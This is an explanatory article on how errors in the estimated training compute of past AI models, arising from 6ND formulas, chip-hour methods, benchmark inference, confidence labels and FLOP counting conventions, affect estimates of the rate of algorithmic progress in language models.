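# Measurement error in the training compute of past AI models and its effect on estimates of algorithmic progress

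## How trends in algorithmic efficiency are fitted, and where compute figures enter

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Better model designs, training methods and data all contribute to it. Researchers want to know its speed because, together with the growth of hardware and spending, it determines how quickly AI systems improve and how soon expensive capabilities become cheap. Most published estimates for language models put the yearly reduction at a factor of several, though the error bars in a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI range from a factor of about 1.1 to 300.

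Nearly all estimates of algorithmic progress come from tables of past models. Each row lists a model's training compute, some measure of its capability, and its release date. The release date is easy to find, but developers often don't publish the training compute, so somebody has to estimate it, and the result can be wrong by a factor of several.

### Training compute

Training compute, written C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

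A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Training feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. D is the number of tokens processed during training, counting repeats.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND for the transformer, the standard design for language models. Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Almost all the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass,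 which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4N, so the total is about 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. For example, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule leaves out some of the computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this matters little for an ordinary transformer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations more fully for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The formula is therefore fine when N and D are known, but often they aren't.

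### From compute to performance

The usual measure of a language model during training is its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of the training run. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one:

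$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and a perplexity of about 7.

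A cruder formula is often enough for fitting trends. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a developer divides training compute, C, well between parameters and tokens, loss falls roughly as C to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and most trend estimates rely on that line.

### Rates and halving times

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. For example, if a training method developed since then lets a model reach the same performance with a third of the compute, each unit of physical compute counts as three units of effective compute.

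The rate of algorithmic progress, *a*, is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance, in natural-log units. The halving time is ln 2 / *a*, and it is also the time in which algorithms alone double effective compute. Authors report the same quantity in several forms, which makes papers harder to compare than they should be:

| Compute needed falls by | Orders of magnitude a year | *a* | Halving time |
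|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 0.30 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 3× a year | 0.48 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 6× a year | 0.78 | 1.79 | 4.6 months |
| 10× a year | 1.00 | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 20× a year | 1.30 | 3.00 | 2.8 months |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts a halving time of 8.4 months into a continuous rate of 0.99 per year, which is growth of 2.7× a year. Secondary sources tend to round this to 3×, which can hide real differences between estimates.

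### The rate is a ratio

Most of what follows uses one simple model:

performance = constant + *k* × log(compute) + *m* × date + noise

The compute slope *k* is the rise in performance per unit of log compute when algorithms stay the same. The time trend *m* is the yearly rise in performance at fixed compute. Performance can be measured as the negative log of the loss, a transformed benchmark score, or an index built from many benchmarks.

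The rate *a* is how much log compute can fall each year with performance held fixed. The date term adds *m* to performance each year, which offsets a fall of *m*/*k* in log compute. So *a* = *m*/*k*, and the halving time is (*k*/*m*) × ln 2.

An error in the slope enters this answer twice. Say that performance across the sample rises by *s* a year while log compute grows by *g* a year. A least-squares fit credits *kg* of that rise to compute and leaves the remainder, *s* − *kg*, to the time trend. Dividing by the slope gives

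$$a = \frac{s - kg}{k} = \frac{s}{k} - g$$

In an illustration with invented scores, the true slope is 10 points per order of magnitude of compute and the true time trend is 5 points a year. Compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models. Performance then rises by 12 points a year. The correct rate of algorithmic progress is the time trend divided by the slope, or 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which means the compute needed for a given score halves every 7.2 months.

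If the fit instead returns a slope of 8, dividing by the smaller slope would by itself raise the rate to 5/8, or 0.625. But a slope of 8 also accounts for only 5.6 of the 12 points, so the time trend absorbs the other 6.4. The estimated rate is then 6.4/8 = 0.8, which means a 20% error in the slope produces a 60% error in the rate, and the halving time drops to 4.5 months.

A fitted slope can change simply because compute is counted differently. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent linking loss to compute ranges from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on which of three formulas is used to calculate FLOP per token.

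The simple model also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may be false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests this with scaling experiments. In its comparison of a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM, the saving grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI reports. If that pattern is general, *a* varies with scale. Most published fits assume that it doesn't, and their sensitivity to compute errors is easiest to see under that assumption.

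### Three designs

The five models below are invented. Their scores follow the simple model exactly, with a slope of 10 points per order of magnitude of compute and a time trend of 5 points a year. The correct estimate of algorithmic progress is again 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which is a halving time of 7.2 months.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
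| A | 2020 | 10²¹ | 30 | first |
| B | 2020 | 10²² | 40 | first |
| C | 2022 | 10²¹ | 40 | second |
| D | 2024 | 10²⁵ | 90 | third |
| E | 2024 | 10²⁰ | 40 | fourth |

**Joint regression** fits the slope and the time trend together, using every row. The score is the outcome, and compute and date are the explanatory variables. On the toy table, the regression returns the correct values, 10 and 5.

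In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a regression of this type on 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, with added terms for the developer. They calculated compute as 6ND, using outside estimates of N and D for some large proprietary models. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on their benchmark by 0.789, and release in the last of their three periods rather than the first raised them by 0.692. The efficiency gain between those periods is then 10 to the power 0.692/0.789, or about 7.5-fold, where the exponent is the ratio *m*/*k*.

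*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly more elaborate model and reports a halving time of about eight months. It adds date terms for parameters (N) and data (D) to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the fit uses N and D separately. Each efficiency term is still a date coefficient divided by a scaling coefficient.

The weak point of joint regression is that newer models have both better algorithms and more compute. Their effects can be separated only by using the remaining variation in compute among models of similar age. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

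The second design, a two-step fit, tries to avoid the problem by first estimating the slope of score against compute from models that share the same algorithms and data. In the toy table these are A and B, where ten times the compute gives 10 more points. The second step uses that slope to adjust every score to a common 10²¹ FLOP, which gives 30, 30, 40, 50 and 50, and then measures the rise over time, which is 5 points a year. Compute is the explanatory variable in the first step, and each model's compute is needed again for the adjustment in the second.

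Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the slope of capability against compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168 units of their capability index per natural-log unit of compute. At fixed compute, the index rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues attribute most of their wide uncertainty, from 1× to 50× a year, to the small number of models used to estimate the slope.

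**Fixed-capability comparison.** The last design picks a level of performance, finds successive models that reach it, and fits a line to their compute over time, so it doesn't need a slope relating performance to compute. In the toy table, B, C and E all score 40, and their compute falls from 10²² to 10²¹ to 10²⁰ over four years. Date is now the explanatory variable and compute is the outcome.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this method on image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell 44-fold in seven years, which they report as a halving time of 16 months. They trained most of the models themselves and counted the operations, so they needed few reconstructed figures. Their estimate still depended considerably on AlexNet's training compute, the starting point of the trend.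 AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold.

Choosing an easier or harder performance threshold could also change this kind of estimate by around a factor of ten, according to calculations in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months from three different thresholds. Comparing models released close together can distort these estimates even more. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolated, that is an improvement by a factor of 5¹² a year.

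Ho, Denain and colleagues applied all three designs to their data. The two-step fit gave about 6× a year, the joint regression about 20×, and the fixed-capability comparison a median of about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of design, even if the compute figures are accurate.

Now question one. As a last illustration, keep the toy table as it is but record the compute of model B at double its true value, or at half:

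| Design | Correct record | B recorded at double | B recorded at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint regression | 7.2 months | 6.5 months | 8.0 months |
| Two-step fit | 7.2 months | 4.7 months | 15.3 months |
| Fixed-capability comparison | 7.2 months | 6.3 months | 8.5 months |

The error affects the two-step fit most because that fit's slope is estimated from only two models, one of them the faulty row. A larger family would reduce the effect. A real table has errors of different sizes in many rows, and some may be related to a model's date or design. The remaining question is how such errors in the compute column affect *a*.

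## How the compute of a past model is estimated, and how large the errors are

Doubling one row of a toy table is a mild error compared with those in real tables. The possible error in a real figure depends on whether it came from the developer, a count of operations, the hardware and training time, or, when nothing better exists, the model's benchmark scores.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) listed the training compute of 123 milestone models. Epoch AI expanded that list into the largest public database of training compute figures. By November 2026 it covered 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) had a compute figure. The database has parameter counts for 64% of the models, but most of the other data needed to estimate compute is recorded less often than compute itself. It has the type of chip for 32% of the models, the number of chips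 for 23%, the training time for 15% and the hardware utilization for 2%.

### Figures from the developer

Training compute is easiest to determine when the developer publishes the total, because outsiders don't have to estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that covers these methods, staff then enter the published number. For example, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* includes Inflection-2, a language model whose developer gave a figure of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its announcement. However, developers don't all count operations by the same rules.

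Some developers disclose a model's training compute only relative to another model's. Inflection wrote that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, so Epoch AI applied the 40% to its own estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ and got 8.4 × 10²⁴. That was less than the predecessor, Inflection-2, had used, although Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, and recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵.

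### Counting operations

When there is no published total, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. The formula is a general version of 6ND:

$$C \approx 2 \times \text{connections} \times 3 \times \text{training examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. As in 6ND, the factor of 2 accounts for the compute of the forward pass, and multiplying by 3 adds the backward pass.

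The documentation works through the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model that gave the design its name. The network has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers, and each pair contains three attention sublayers and two fully connected ones. An attention sublayer takes 2.6 × 10⁶ FLOP per token and a fully connected sublayer 1.7 × 10⁷, so the six pairs take about 2.5 × 10⁸. The final layer, which scores every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000, adds 6.1 × 10⁷. That makes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass. The developers trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens altogether, and the total is

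$$7.5 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 3.1 \times 10^{8} \approx 6.97 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Some of these inputs affect the estimate much more than others. The calculation assumes an average sequence length of 20 tokens. Using 100 instead raises the total by only about 2%, because attention between tokens is a small part of the computation in this network. But the total is proportional to both the number of steps and the batch size, so an error in either one changes the total by the same percentage.

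The factor of 3 is approximate too. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the original account of the methods, puts the compute for the backward pass at one to three times that for the forward pass, depending on the layer and the batch size. Even those extremes would change the total by only a third.

Calculation mistakes can cause much larger errors, and that article contains one. It gives 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP per image for the first layer of a hypothetical video network, which applies 16 filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels and 5 channels, to an image of 400 × 400 pixels. A hand calculation gives 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP, because the layer produces 200 × 200 × 16 outputs and each takes 125 multiplications and about as many additions. The published figure is 6,400 times too high because it uses the squares of the image's height and width, whereas the formula in the article's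 own table multiplies the height and width by the square of the filter size. The total for the whole network is about 700 times too high.

The network is hypothetical, so no database entry depends on that number. But the same faulty formula for this kind of layer appears in the table of layers in Epoch AI's later documentation, where somebody might use it on a real image model. Reviewers would probably catch the resulting error, because Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, written for contributors, asks them to check whether a model seems to use much more or less compute than others of the same year. Such a check will catch an error of 700× but not one of 3×.

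### Chips, time and utilization

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the architecture:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

A chip's peak speed is the maximum FLOP per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves.

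Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 NVIDIA V100 chips for one day, or of one such chip for 2,500 days. It gave neither the utilization nor the number format, meaning how many bits the chips used to store each number. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and a utilization of 30%:

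$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 125 \times 10^{12} \times 0.3 = 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At a utilization of 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²², or 1.7 times as much. Both utilizations are plausible, since Epoch AI puts the usual range for large distributed runs at 30–50%.

The evidence for that range is decent for large, well-run projects. Epoch AI cites a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that reached 43–52% while trying hard to maximize utilization, and Google's 56.5% for its LaMDA model. Lower values include 25% for GPT-3 and a subjective guess of 10% for projects that don't optimize much. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a piece of student coursework, summarized the 61 utilization values then in the database. They range from 17% to 56%, with a mean of 37% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If they were lognormal, 90% of them would lie within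 a factor of about 1.6 of the median. The real spread across all models is probably wider, because developers who publish their utilization are likely to be the ones who worked on improving it.

The number format is a bigger risk, because chips are much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. In Epoch AI's yearly averages for the hardware in papers, the peak 16-bit speed was 3 to 12 times the peak 32-bit speed between 2017 and 2021. When a paper doesn't give the format, the annotator has to infer it. The article suggests assuming 32-bit for work before 2019 and 16-bit for big models from companies, which have engineers to make the faster format work. For academic models it suggests assuming the software's default settings, based on asking a few PhD students, most of whom hadn't tried to speed up their training runs.

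MedBERT, a medical model, is a typical case. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which speed up 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI judges that these missing details alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. For example, at 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second and 30% utilization, a week on a V100 is 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a quarter of that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

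When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI recommends using the average peak speed for the year of publication, taken from 35 papers. With so few papers, the averages vary a lot from year to year. The 32-bit figure is 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second for 2018 and 6.8 × 10¹³ for 2019. Two identical training runs with unnamed chips, one published in December 2018 and the other a month later, would get compute estimates that differ by a factor of seven.

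Even chip-hours can be misinterpreted if it's unclear what they cover. Meta reported 3.3 million chip-hours for its Llama 2 models, of which 1.72 million went to the largest, with 70 billion parameters. If Meta had published only the total, anyone who took it to be for the largest model would have overestimated that model's compute by a factor of 1.9.

### Checking one method against the other

For a few models there is enough information to use both methods. When Epoch AI compared them, the two estimates differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. For Llama 2 70B, a newer model, Epoch AI calculated 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from chip-hours and an assumed utilization of 40%, while 6ND with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³. The gap is 9%, and assuming a utilization of 43.5% would make the estimates equal.

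This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from unusually well-documented models. It also can't rule out errors that affect both methods, such as a training phase that the developers never mentioned. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends in compute, they allowed for error by multiplying each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, which was about the gap between the two methods.

*How Green Can AI Be?* (Morand, Ligozat and Névéol, 2024), a study of the energy used in AI training, compares two calculations of chip-hours across 87 models. The first multiplies the reported number of chips by the reported training time. The second divides the FLOP figure in Epoch AI's database by the chip's peak speed, which gives the hours that a perfectly efficient run would have needed. The reported hours were proportional to the calculated ones, with a ratio that implies a utilization of about 27%.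 The fit explained 98% of the variance in log chip-hours.

Checking compute figures against hardware use is partly circular, because some of the FLOP figures were calculated from chip-hours and an assumed utilization of about 30%. Dividing those figures by the chips' peak output over the same hours just returns the assumed utilization. A high share of explained variance is also easy to get when training runs differ in size by many orders of magnitude, because an error of a factor of two barely shows on that scale.

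Morand and colleagues had both estimates for 106 models and dropped 19 as anomalies, but those 19 are at least as informative as the rest. In some cases, the FLOP figure covered the training of a base model while the hours covered only its later fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), so both figures may be correct. In others, according to Morand and colleagues, the database's FLOP figure was based on the wrong peak speed for the chip, which is a real error in the compute column. Most figures may therefore be accurate to within a factor of two, while a minority are wrong by much more.

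### Inference from benchmark scores

For many commercial models, the developer discloses neither the size of the network nor the hardware. Epoch AI then estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to convert the model's score into an amount of compute, and takes the median across benchmarks as the estimate.

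Newer models get better scores from the same compute, which would distort the estimates. To limit this, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The estimates include 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models use extra compute when answering, so their scores may not relate to training compute in the same way.

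To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated them from their scores:

| Held out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
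| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0, which is smaller than one might expect for estimates based only on test scores. Five of the seven estimates are too high, but seven is too few to show a bias. The test is probably easier than the real task, because every model tested is openly released and from much the same period, while the method is meant for closed models whose efficiency outsiders can't check.

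These estimates are also a problem for studies of algorithmic progress, because they assume the relationship between compute and performance that those studies are meant to measure. Epoch AI says to exclude them from such analyses, and a field in the database records the estimation method so that users can identify them.

Compute can also be estimated indirectly from the cost of training. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the reported cost of training and a cloud provider's price for renting chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. It took that to mean between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵.

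### Parameter counts, data and repeated passes

Some studies, including one by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, use parameter count (N) and token count (D) separately, so errors in N and D matter even when a study doesn't multiply them to estimate compute.

Parameter counts are usually the more reliable of the two. Developers often publish them, and when they don't, an annotator can add up the parameters in each layer if the paper describes the architecture. Epoch AI's sum for the original Transformer is 2.1 × 10⁸, which matches the 213 million in the paper. If the developer publishes neither the count nor the architecture, the parameter count is as much of a guess as the compute.

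Data is messier, because the number of tokens a model processes is the size of its dataset multiplied by the number of passes. Epoch AI's 2024 guide says to record the number of distinct data points, without multiplying by passes. At that time, the guide measured language datasets in words and gave a rule of thumb for converting from tokens. Anyone who uses the dataset size column as D in 6ND has to convert words back into tokens and multiply by the number of passes, which is recorded for only 22% of models.

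Assuming a single pass through the training data is reasonable for many large language models. Llama 2, for example, made one pass through its 2 trillion tokens. The assumption can be badly wrong for older and smaller models. Malik found a median of 15 passes among the 791 entries that recorded the number. Developers may be more likely to mention the number when it isn't one, so the median for all models could be lower. The number of passes also matters for estimates in computer vision, where most papers on image classifiers don't report compute. Erdil and Besiroglu used estimates reconstructed from the architecture, the size of the dataset and the number of passes.

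Multiplying the batch size by the number of training steps avoids this problem. It gives the amount of data processed, including repeats, as in the 7.5 billion tokens of the Transformer example. Suppose the training text for such a run had 100 million distinct tokens. The model would have gone through it 75 times, and a compute estimate that assumed one pass would be 75 times too low. But the database has a batch size for only 7% of models.

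### Confidence labels as error sizes

Each entry in the database can have a label indicating its uncertainty. Epoch AI defines the three main labels by 90% intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for Confident, 10 for Likely and 31 for Speculative.

Epoch AI rates an entry Confident if the developer reported everything, or if the only assumption is small, such as a utilization between 0.3 and 0.5. MedBERT is rated Likely because its number format is unknown. Speculative entries rely mostly on credible ranges for unreported values. The documentation gives the example of GPT-4, whose compute Epoch AI estimated from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database's main page, adds that some developers say only that training took "months" or that the data included "trillions" of points.

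A regression needs standard deviations. If errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation is the logarithm of the factor divided by 1.645. For Confident entries that is log₁₀(3)/1.645, or 0.29 orders of magnitude. The last column gives the number of entries with each label among the 386 notable models that had a compute figure in July 2024, as counted by Morand and colleagues:

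| Label | 90% interval, either way | Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | One standard deviation as a factor | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 0.29 | 2× | 116 |
| Likely | 10× | 0.61 | 4× | 65 |
| Speculative | 31× | 0.91 | 8× | 36 |
| Unknown | none | none | none | 169 |

Of these figures, 30% were labeled Confident, 17% Likely and 9% Speculative, while 44% had no stated uncertainty. Coverage has since improved. In November 2026, 95% of all entries in Epoch AI's database had a status in this field, although not every status comes with an interval.

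If the intervals are read literally and all the uncertainty is in compute, the errors for the 217 models with one of the three main labels have a combined standard deviation of 0.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.5. The Speculative models are a sixth of the group but contribute nearly half of the variance, so dropping them would improve a fit more than refining the estimates for the Confident models.

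The literal reading is probably too pessimistic for many entries. The label describes the most uncertain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model with well-documented compute gets a worse label if its dataset is poorly documented. Epoch AI notes, however, that compute is typically the most uncertain of the three. The categories are also broad, and a Confident entry may have a compute figure that comes directly from the developer and has almost no error. The factor of 1.7 between the two estimation methods is well within the Confident interval.

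If the estimate for GPT-4 were graded Speculative, its interval would run from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is only about twice the compute of GPT-3, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI uses different grades in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and there it gives GPT-4 the middle grade, "Low-precision", rather than Speculative.

The normal distribution gives large errors very little probability. Under the Confident label, an error of a factor of 100 would be almost seven standard deviations from the mean and should never happen. But wrong peak speeds, confusion between base models and fine-tuned ones, and misapplied formulas can all produce errors far outside the stated interval, whatever the label.

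Many of the labels also predate their numerical intervals. In early 2024 Epoch AI still defined the labels in words. *Likely*, for example, meant that the annotator knew most of the key information but had made assumptions about some inputs. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the switch to 90% intervals to June 2024 and mentions no regrading of older entries, so some labels may express an annotator's general impression, with an interval attached later. Lower and upper bounds on each model's compute would be much more useful. The database has columns for them, but in the copy that Malik analysed, only 26 of the 1,379 entries with a compute figure had a lower bound and 41 had an upper bound.

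### Revisions and missing figures

Compute figures change when somebody finds a mistake or new information comes out. Under the 2024 guide, a reviewer comments on the cell with their reasoning and, ideally, a better estimate. Staff then overwrite the old value. If nobody can supply a correction, staff mark the entry as Wrong, which removes it from the public table of notable models. A column shows when the row last changed, but not what it contained before.

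Epoch AI's changelog lists changes to definitions and documentation, but not the old and new values for individual models, so two researchers who download the table a year apart may use different figures for the same model without knowing it. Some entries are also provisional from the start. The figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, dates from when the model was still in training. Researchers can make their figures traceable by saving a dated copy of the table and publishing it with their analysis.

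For recent models, the more common problem is a missing estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected systems, using evidence up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including all those from 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a result on the time-horizon test of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Costa selected the systems for this audit rather than covering every release, so the exact shares mean little, but the difference between open and closed models is large.

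The share of models with a compute figure is also falling in Epoch AI's database. The copy in Malik's March 2026 report listed 3,237 models, 1,379 of them with a compute figure. By November the database had 494 more models but only 50 more compute figures.

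## Conventions for counting FLOP

Two people with complete records of the same training run can still report different FLOP totals, because they may disagree about which operations to count, whether to include work that the chips did twice, and which stages of development belong to training. Most of the choices about which operations to count change a large model's total by at most a factor of two, but one can change it by a factor of 18.

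GPT-3 is a useful example because its dimensions are public. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the network. Its developers trained it on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The 6ND formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the training run.

### Multiply-adds

Epoch AI counts a multiply-add (one multiplication followed by one addition) as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers usually state chip speeds. Hoffmann and colleagues also count two.

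Some papers report multiply-adds instead, which for GPT-3 would be 1.6 × 10²³. This is common in work on image classifiers, where authors sometimes label the multiply-add count "FLOPs". Anyone who copies such a figure into a table of training compute without converting it records half the true value.

### Embeddings and the output layer

The sizes of a language model's input and output layers depend on its vocabulary. The input layer, called the embedding layer, is a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. The model only looks up rows in this table, which takes almost no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts the layer as zero FLOP. The output layer scores every vocabulary entry as the possible next token, which requires a matrix multiplication. Some models use the same matrix for both layers.

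If N is the published parameter count, it includes the embedding table, so the formula 6ND counts arithmetic that never happens. For the original Transformer, 6ND with all 210 million parameters gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 36% more than Epoch AI's count of the operations, because about 62 million of those parameters are in embedding tables. In GPT-3, the table holds only about 0.4% of the parameters, so including it hardly changes the estimate.

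Leaving out the output layer causes a larger error in the opposite direction. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of this error for 16 models. The omission lowers the compute figure by 8% for the largest model, which has 902 million parameters, and by 94% for the smallest, which has 5.2 million.

### Attention and the causal mask

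The length-dependent computation that 6ND leaves out is attention, in which a transformer compares tokens with each other. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula that includes it. For a model with *l* layers and width *d*, trained on texts of *T* tokens,

$$\text{FLOP per token} = 6N + 12\,l\,d\,T$$

This formula counts comparisons between every token and every other. But a model that predicts the next token can use only earlier ones, so a "causal mask" blocks half of the comparisons. Efficient software skips the blocked half, so Porian and colleagues use 6*ldT for the second term. They think Hoffmann and colleagues' term is twice as large because it doesn't account for the mask.

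In a transformer of the usual shape, N is about 12*ld*². Attention then adds a fraction *T*/(6*d*) to the total, or *T*/(12*d*) with the mask. For GPT-3, that is 2.8%, or 1.4% with the mask. The small models in Porian and colleagues' study are much narrower, so attention adds 10% to 21% even with the mask. Attention also adds more when the texts are longer. If a model of GPT-3's shape were trained entirely on texts of 128,000 tokens, masked attention would add 87%.

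The 6ND estimate can be quite wrong for a model with an unusual shape. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep transformers, includes a model with 63 layers but a width of only 256. It has 49.8 million non-embedding parameters and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The detailed count is 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2.8 times the 6ND estimate using those parameters. Attention and the vocabulary layers account for most of the difference.

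The effect can also be noticeable in a large model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so 6N is 222 billion FLOP per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens. It also reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, with each chip running at 385 trillion FLOP per second if the count allows for the mask and 432 trillion if it doesn't. Dividing the chips' total daily FLOP by the number of tokens they processed that day gives 250 billion FLOP per token with the mask and 280 billion without it. The highest of these three counts of the same computation is 26% above the lowest.

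### Active and total parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large set of subnetworks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token.

Compute depends on the active parameters, and Epoch AI counts only those. Using the total in 6ND would give about 4,000 billion FLOP per token, 18 times the correct figure. For the earlier DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion parameters and 21 billion active, the result would be 11 times too high. Either error would fall outside the factor-of-10 interval of Epoch AI's Likely label. The mistake is easy to make because developers usually put the total in the headline.

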